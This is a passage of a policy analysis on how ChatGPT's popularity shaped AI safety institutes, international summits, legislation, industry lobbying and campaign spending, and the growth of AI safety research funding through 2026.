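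The government said the money was also meant to build national capability in foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT, and to help public services and businesses use them safely. Its white paper of 29 March had proposed light regulation of AI through existing regulators, without a new law. ChatGPT's first visible effect on British policy was therefore to make ministers want a share of the new technology, which fits the pessimistic account at least as well as the hopeful one.

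Safety became a leading concern over the following weeks. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a joint statement afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. In June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, which people had come to describe as a threat to humanity. It traces the concern to the public release of well-known models in late 2022 and early 2023, and treats the ability to define what a technology is about as a form of power.

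Cheung's explanation fits the change in the taskforce's purpose better than it fits the original funding of £100 million. ChatGPT seems to have prompted the government to create a taskforce with money and direct access to the prime minister. The experts' warnings then seem to have helped turn it towards extreme risks, when it might otherwise have spent its money on British chatbots.

The idea was not entirely new to British officials either. In its 2021 AI strategy, the government had said that it took the long-term risk of badly aligned general AI seriously. It had done little about that risk, but some people in Whitehall had evidently been thinking about the problem before there was a crisis, much as Kingdon would expect.

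### The British institute

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first public body of its kind. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped its concern with bias and free speech to focus on crime and national security. The new name worried some safety researchers, but much of the work on dangerous capabilities continued.

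Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who now attends cabinet, told an audience at Imperial College London that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). The institute tests the most powerful models before their release, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). In late 2024, for example, it worked with its American counterpart to measure how much new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could help with biology, hacking and software development. It has also released its testing software for others to use.

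The British institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Companies give it access voluntarily, and no British law requires them to wait for its results or act on them. A bad result might still embarrass a company or lead it to fix a weakness, but that depends on the company.

Narayan compared the present situation with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people to oversee thousands of mills. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports the case for the institute, since a small body with real expertise can grow. But the inspectors of 1833 had a law to enforce and could enter a mill without the owner's permission, while Britain has so far built the institute's expertise without passing a comparable law.

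The government kept funding the institute after the first wave of alarm had passed. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, HM Treasury (2026) announced on 24 October 2026 an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. The package also included £165 million for defences against biological threats and £130 million for defences against cyberattacks. Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the total for AI safety and British technology firms was more than £700 million by Budget day. The institute received about a sixth of that, and much of the rest was for chips, companies and skills.

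ChatGPT's launch is an unlikely explanation for this new money. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing in the preceding months. Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* that software flaws had pushed government websites across Europe offline in the week before the announcement. Governments usually settle their budgets over months, so the website failures probably affected how ministers presented the package more than what was in it. ChatGPT's launch more plausibly helps explain why Britain already had a testing body to give the £120 million to.

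### The American institute

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under President Trump, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and focused it more on national security and foreign competitors. By autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is now the president's preferred term for AI.

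Under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI should bring technical experts into government, develop tests and standards, track American and foreign models, and share its findings with industry and other countries. Its funding has not grown to match these duties. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP put CAISI's working budget nearer to $15 million because it included a temporary loan from another government fund.

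IFP, a think tank, estimated that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the plan. It also put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. The extra £120 million that Britain announced in October is worth about $161 million, or 16 years of the American centre's current appropriation. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it spent the same fraction of its government budget on this as Britain does. Most of the leading companies are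 American, so public interest in their products has not been enough to secure comparable funding for testing them.

The centre has still done useful work. Besides the joint tests of 2024, it published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, and found serious security weaknesses in them. In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the research come out where possible. ABC News reported that the centre's reports had still not resumed by November. In October, one of its partners, Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, released DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)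 described it as the first from their collaboration.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters (2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*), which cited the news site The Information. Critics fear that political appointees could now alter or bury the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

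Like the British institute, the American centre has no power to block a model. It has a role in the administration's voluntary framework for testing advanced systems before deployment. LaCasse reported in September that the White House had described the framework to a few technology companies but not to the public. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and a non-profit sued to obtain them.

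In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill provides $20 million a year, although Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for the larger sum but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure.

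### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits began as a direct international response to the alarm of 2023. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November of that year. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several governments and companies also agreed to work together on testing models before release, and Britain commissioned a scientific report on the risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

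Bengio's group kept the easiest promise, which was to produce a report. The International AI Safety Report now appears regularly, with updates between editions. The promise of testing also led to work, including joint British and American tests, but companies still decide which testers get access and when.

Some scholars thought the agenda too narrow from the start. In *Governance fix*, Ulnicane (2024) examined the Bletchley summit and early work on generative AI by the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich countries. Ulnicane found that governments focused mainly on managing risk, gave the public a small role, and largely ignored what the technology should be for. A few governments and companies were deciding how to govern chat assistants that millions of people used. Safety researchers might reply that they had been asking for risk management. But if only officials and specialists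 help make a policy, few people will defend it when the officials change.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. About a dozen companies had such a framework by early 2025, so many of them kept at least the promise to publish. However, each company set its own thresholds, and nobody had the authority to penalise a company that ignored them.

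Safety lost its central place at the Paris summit in February 2025. France called the event the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public benefit. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States objected to heavy regulation, while Britain complained that the text did not adequately address national security or global governance.

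India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House, said afterwards that people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI, because many hear "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* quotes him and adds, as another example, that the G7's main priority on AI risk at its last meeting was child safety. The G7 ministers mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction in their declaration, but not loss of control.

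The decline fits Kingdon's account, in which attention fades after a focusing event unless a new shock renews the alarm. But American voters had also elected a president who opposed much of his predecessor's AI policy, and each host country had its own industry and interests to promote. The summits might have looked different if Britain had run them all.

### New promises in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 led to another set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September. The commitments were voluntary, and Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In November, ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

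On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government is due to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. This agreement is more definite than the voluntary commitments companies made to President Biden in 2023, because anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor. It is less clear what happens if the auditor finds a problem. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but they work under laws that punish false accounts.

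Britain is again seeking international action on AI. On 30 November Andy Burnham, now prime minister, called for an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Such an agreement would be valuable because the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it is still a proposal. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but Britain, which has the best-known safety institute, may have to wait some time for an AI law.

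### Laws that bind companies

China was the first large country to regulate chat assistants directly. Its regulators published draft rules in April 2023, and a revised version took effect that August. A company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that might influence opinion, so officials can keep a product off the market. Much of the rules' purpose is political censorship. They show that a government can regulate chat assistants quickly, but they are a poor example of popularity helping the kind of safety that worried researchers mean.

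ChatGPT influenced the European Union's AI Act but did not start it. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and member states were already discussing how to handle general-purpose models before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's success then made these models a central issue in the negotiations. Under the final version, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, require the developer to withdraw a model.

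That is real authority over a release, but the Commission still has to be willing to use it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* warns that companies could plainly break the Act's rules without facing meaningful penalties, and points to Europe's weak enforcement of its social media law. It is too early to know whether the warning is right.

In the United States, national policy has depended mostly on presidents. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) includes a section on governing the most advanced models, but it is a discussion draft, which is an early step towards a law. The people who described the Senate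 negotiations in September thought the bill being negotiated was the only realistic chance of passing safety legislation before the November elections.

States have gone further. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York followed with a similar one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more bills in 2026, according to LaCasse. One gives a state agency until January 2028 to designate independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. The other sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. If the companies keep to the White House timetable, they will have hired their auditors two years before that deadline. Neither bill requires a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, which was part of a broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

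## The industry's influence on AI policy

Chat assistants' popularity drew governments' attention, but it also made the companies behind them rich and gave them a large stake in any rules that followed. If those companies used their money and access to weaken the rules, that harm must be subtracted from the gains in the hopeful account. There is fairly good evidence that companies weakened rules in Brussels and California. Their spending on the 2026 American elections seems to have achieved much less.

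### Revenue and lobbyists

In August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) called it the most valuable startup in the world. A company of that size can lose a lot of money if a law delays one of its products. ChatGPT's launch contributed only indirectly to Anthropic's wealth, since much of the company's revenue comes from businesses and programmers. Google and Microsoft also had large lobbying operations long before 2022.

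Far more organisations lobbied on AI after the launch. OpenSecrets, an American group that tracks money in politics, found 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and more than 450 in 2023. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. The OpenSecrets count includes universities and non-profits as well as AI companies, so it doesn't measure opposition to regulation. Some of the growth was a response to Congress, where members were proposing many more AI bills.

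Supporters of stricter rules have a much smaller workforce than the industry. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that about 500 people work on AI safety governance, and that only about a fifth of them do advocacy rather than research.

### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief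 executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. (Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million.) Bores lost, although Public First, which wanted more regulation, had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

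Both networks were much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, put Leading the Future's general-election spending at $7.4 million by 26 October, when the network still had $34 million in cash. The network had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules.

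Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

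Campaign money can still influence politicians without deciding elections. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to candidates in safe seats, who may remember the help, and a legislator who watched the attack on Bores might hesitate to write a similar law. But Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that lawmakers and White House officials were treating AI leaders as a political liability, which makes donations from them less attractive.

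### Access to officials in Brussels

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

Industry already had an advantage before ChatGPT. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings on AI involving members of the European Parliament in 2023, compared with 56% from 2019 to 2022. The ten-point rise is a better guide to what changed after ChatGPT than the 2023 figure alone, although negotiations on the AI Act also reached their decisive stage that year. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* reported that the next Commission held only 16% of its meetings on all subjects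 with civil society, so the 12% for AI meetings in 2023 was not far from the Commission's usual practice.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which drew on internal documents and lobbying data, found that ChatGPT had increased discussion of rules for foundation models. Large technology companies then lobbied to avoid or minimise those rules, and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all travelled to Europe to meet leading politicians. In autumn 2023 France, Germany and Italy blocked binding rules on developing these models. The same organisation's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes this reversal to pressure from the companies.

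The French and German governments also had their own reasons to protect local AI companies, even without visits from American executives. France had a promising developer in Mistral AI, which opened a lobbying office that summer, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The industry's influence came from small European challengers as well as the American giants.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that the final 36-hour negotiation over the AI Act, in December 2023, severely weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models and left important safeguards to a voluntary code of practice. The Act still went further than the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which contained no specific duties for such models. ChatGPT's popularity probably left Europe with stricter rules for these models than it had first planned, and lobbying then made them weaker than Parliament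 wanted.

### Generative AI as an opportunity for large firms

*Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) argues that large technology companies can go beyond ordinary lobbying and use their technological monopoly and political influence to reshape policy themselves. The analysis uses Kingdon's framework of problems, solutions and political moods. It treats the launch of ChatGPT and the rapid spread of generative AI as a focusing event that further concentrated power in these companies.

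A follow-up from the National University of Singapore, *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, describes the paper's term for such companies, "super policy entrepreneurs", which are active in all three parts of Kingdon's framework and at every stage of policymaking. Since 2023, for example, company leaders have helped define the problem by signing the extinction statement and supplied a solution by writing their own safety frameworks. Their meetings with heads of government also gave them a chance to influence the politics.

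This explains companies' access to policymakers better than it explains what came of that access. The largest developers want different laws, and by 2026 they were funding opposing campaigns. They also struggle to get laws passed. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings in September 2026 as meeting political intransigence in Washington. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement. Stopping a bill is generally easier than passing one, because opponents can block it in committee, in a vote or through a veto.

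### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the most important test of industry opposition in the United States. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced it that February. It applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage.

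OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Opponents outside the industry included the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi, and several academics feared that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it.

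*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) lists Anthropic among the public opponents of SB 1047. That was true in July 2024, but in August legislators accepted several of the company's proposals. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue companies that had not yet caused harm. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Industry pressure had therefore weakened the bill before it reached the governor.

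Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it selected models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
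| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No |
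| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Duty of reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |

SB 53 also selects models by size, the feature Newsom had criticised, and adds a test based on the developer's wealth. The biggest change from the vetoed bill was in how much the law demanded. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to the outcome than the veto message implied, but it doesn't prove it, because Newsom had also commissioned a report from academics who recommended starting with transparency. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about every eight minutes.

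### Companies that ask for regulation

Some companies say they want stricter rules than governments have given them. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said that week that there was no path forward without regulation. A company can want this sincerely and still have a commercial motive, because if it slows down alone it loses customers to rivals that a law would also slow. Despite calling for limits, Brockman is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. Social Europe described the same pattern in 2023, when companies publicly asked for rules and privately resisted any that would apply to foundation models.

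On the same day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline of federal legislation for the most advanced models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Sacks argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs. For example, a $10 million compliance bill would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a startup with $20 million in revenue. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks was especially concerned about businesses with many small custom models, since a large laboratory may have only one family of models to assess.

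An AI law's effect depends largely on which models and companies it covers. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill by Anthropic that treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. A fixed threshold will also cover more companies over time as computing gets cheaper. Yet Sacks accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would meet much of the objection to the threshold, but it would also exempt small developers whose downloadable models worry some safety advocates.

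Amodei's essay partly replies to this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. A company seeking protection would more naturally ask for one national rule and immunity from lawsuits. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had proposed in September relying on product liability instead of an approval system, whereas Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability alone is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

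The compulsory wait between models that Amodei proposes would mainly affect the leading laboratories, so it would be a poor way to burden startups. It could still help Anthropic by preserving the current order among them. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

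Safety advocates complained instead that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to have been put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company's opening offer shows what it would settle for. Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because a law can cover too many companies and still demand too little of the largest ones.

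## New money for safety research

AI companies' commercial success, which pays for their lobbyists, has also begun to fund safety research. The field will have by far its best-funded year yet in 2026. Optimists about ChatGPT's effect count the new research money among the main gains, but most of the growth came in 2025 and 2026, and the largest donor attributes it to the speed of AI progress, not to public alarm.

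### Yearly funding, 2017 to 2026

That donor is Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began funding AI safety work in 2015.

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, is the most useful guide to the early years. It collects older estimates and adds up the grants in funders' public databases. The count covers research on the risks of advanced AI and excludes subjects such as privacy and disinformation. For recent years, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists every significant funder but describes many of its numbers as best guesses. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the funder's own totals as of September 2026.

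| Year | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All AI safety spending, by an estimate from the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | $40 million | Donors in the effective altruism movement, by an estimate from the careers group 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | All spending on reducing AI risk, by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate |
| 2022 | $32 million | The FTX Future Fund alone, February to August (McAleese) |
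| 2023 | $80 million | Open Philanthropy ($46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4 million) (McAleese) |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security, and training and recruitment (Coefficient Giving) |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, as expected in September |

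These rows do not form a single series. Open Philanthropy's giving appears to rise from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024, but the later figure covers more kinds of grant. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical safety grants alone at $46 million in 2024, the same as McAleese's 2023 total, though that total covers a different set of grants. The 2024 increase may therefore have been modest, but technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million.

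Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding at $409 million, about $58 million more than the funder's own figure. Manifund reached its total by adding the grants of two public funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Manifund and Coefficient Giving both put the 2026 total at about $1 billion. These figures are commitments, and recipients will spend part of the money later. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might resist, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three.

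Manifund's estimates for all funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are somewhat too high because they count some money twice when it passes through two funders. Some of the 2026 entries are only targets. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. Even after a large reduction for these problems, funding has roughly tripled in a year. McAleese found that the major funds had previously grown by an average of about $13 million a year.

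### FTX and the missing jump of 2023

The main funds' records show no jump in 2023, when funding should have jumped if ChatGPT's fame had quickly persuaded donors to give more. But a coincidence makes the records hard to interpret.

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which by August had given about $32 million to AI safety projects, by McAleese's estimate. That was more in six months than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the field's second-largest donor, gave to AI safety in all of 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. The Future Fund closed, and the bankruptcy process forced many recipients to return grants made after 11 August. Money from new donors in 2023 therefore partly replaced FTX's, so total funding could show no growth from 2022 to 2023 even if ChatGPT had brought in tens of millions of dollars.

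The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a cleaner test, since its money came mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and not from FTX. Manifund puts the fund's yearly totals for all causes at $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The total rose to $64 million in 2026, but only because Moskovitz joined as a second funder. Tallinn's own share of the main 2026 round was about $34 million, close to the fund's total in 2023. He also gives through other channels, so his overall giving may have risen. But he was worried about AI long before most people had heard of chatbots, so their popularity is unlikely to have changed his views much.

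Coefficient Giving was also an early believer, but in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) it admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI was making technical safety work more valuable, and said it was now catching up. According to the CEO's letter, the change came after the technical safety team concluded in early 2025 that more capable models had made safety experiments easier, and that a shortage of money and people was now holding the field back more than a shortage of good research ideas. The team published a list of research directions it wanted to fund and made over 200 grants that year.

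This reasoning resembles Christiano's view that most useful safety work becomes possible once researchers have powerful systems to study. It depends on the models improving, which could have happened without a hundred million people talking to one of them. Popularity may have sped up that improvement, but the comparison should also count the faster progress as a drawback.

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's CEO, Alexander Berger, wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September it was on course to nearly triple, with $352 million committed in August alone. Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the increase: many experts now expect AI to transform the world sooner than they used to, and the funder expects a wave of new donations that existing organisations should be ready to use.

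Popular products do play some part in the funder's judgement about timelines. The evidence that persuaded the head of its AI grant-making included AI companies' extraordinary revenue growth and that person's own daily use of AI, both of which depend on products that people want. But a donor who concludes from a company's accounts that powerful AI is near is responding to something different from the public fear of 2023.

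ChatGPT could also have increased funding more slowly, by drawing people into the field. Donors need competent people to fund, and Coefficient Giving says that AI progress has greatly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety, as well as the political appetite for advocacy. If someone took up AI safety in 2023 because of ChatGPT, trained for a year and founded an organisation in 2025, the resulting grant would be part of the boom. The funding totals don't show which grant recipients would have entered the field anyway.

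### Donors moved by concern

A few new donors fit the hopeful account fairly well. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to make quick grants with money from several donors. Since September 2023, it has raised more than $30 million and made over 150 grants. Coefficient Giving later said it was glad the fund had been backing technical work while Coefficient itself was still catching up.

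On 14 September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Jacob Coxon's resignation had brought AI risk back into the news that month, but the coverage probably did not prompt the commitment, since large gifts usually take longer to arrange than a news story lasts. Beckers had co-founded the foundation behind the fund in 2023, and it had supported safety groups since then.

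These sums help their recipients but are small compared with the rest of the funding. The total that the Tactical Opportunities Fund reports having raised is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

A huge donation doesn't require a popular product either. In 2021, before any chat assistant was famous, the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than all the funders on Manifund's list combined gave in 2025. McAleese sensibly left it out of the totals, because a donation is not the same as research. The institute's published grants for 2025 came to about $7 million. It also spends money on its own campaigns, but the gap between the donation and the grants shows why pledges shouldn't be counted as work done.

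### Wealth from the products

A popular product can also bring in money for safety research by making its owners rich, even if it frightens no one. This money could eventually matter far more than donations from worried outsiders.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controlling the company and owning about 26% of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, put its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity's. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, none of which Manifund counts as AI safety funding.

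The foundation's safety work falls under its "AI resilience" programme, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Manifund extrapolated its estimate of $250 million for 2026 from that announcement. The foundation had not published a list of recipients by 1 November.

Only some of this money will go to what McAleese would call AI safety. The programme covers defence against engineered diseases, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early staff had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, and that the company's foundation now sees this as one part of a larger task. That view is reasonable, but it means the headline figure is a poor guide to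 spending on controlling advanced AI.

Even $250 million would be about 0.15% of the foundation's holdings. Most of those holdings are shares in a private company, which are hard to sell quickly, and a new foundation needs time to hire. Its giving has since sped up, and by December the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments across all its programmes and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Zaremba mentions $25 billion for AI resilience and disease research "in the years ahead", but doesn't give a date or say how the money would be divided between the two.

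Anthropic's shareholders may have even more to give. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. It offers to match employees' donations at up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

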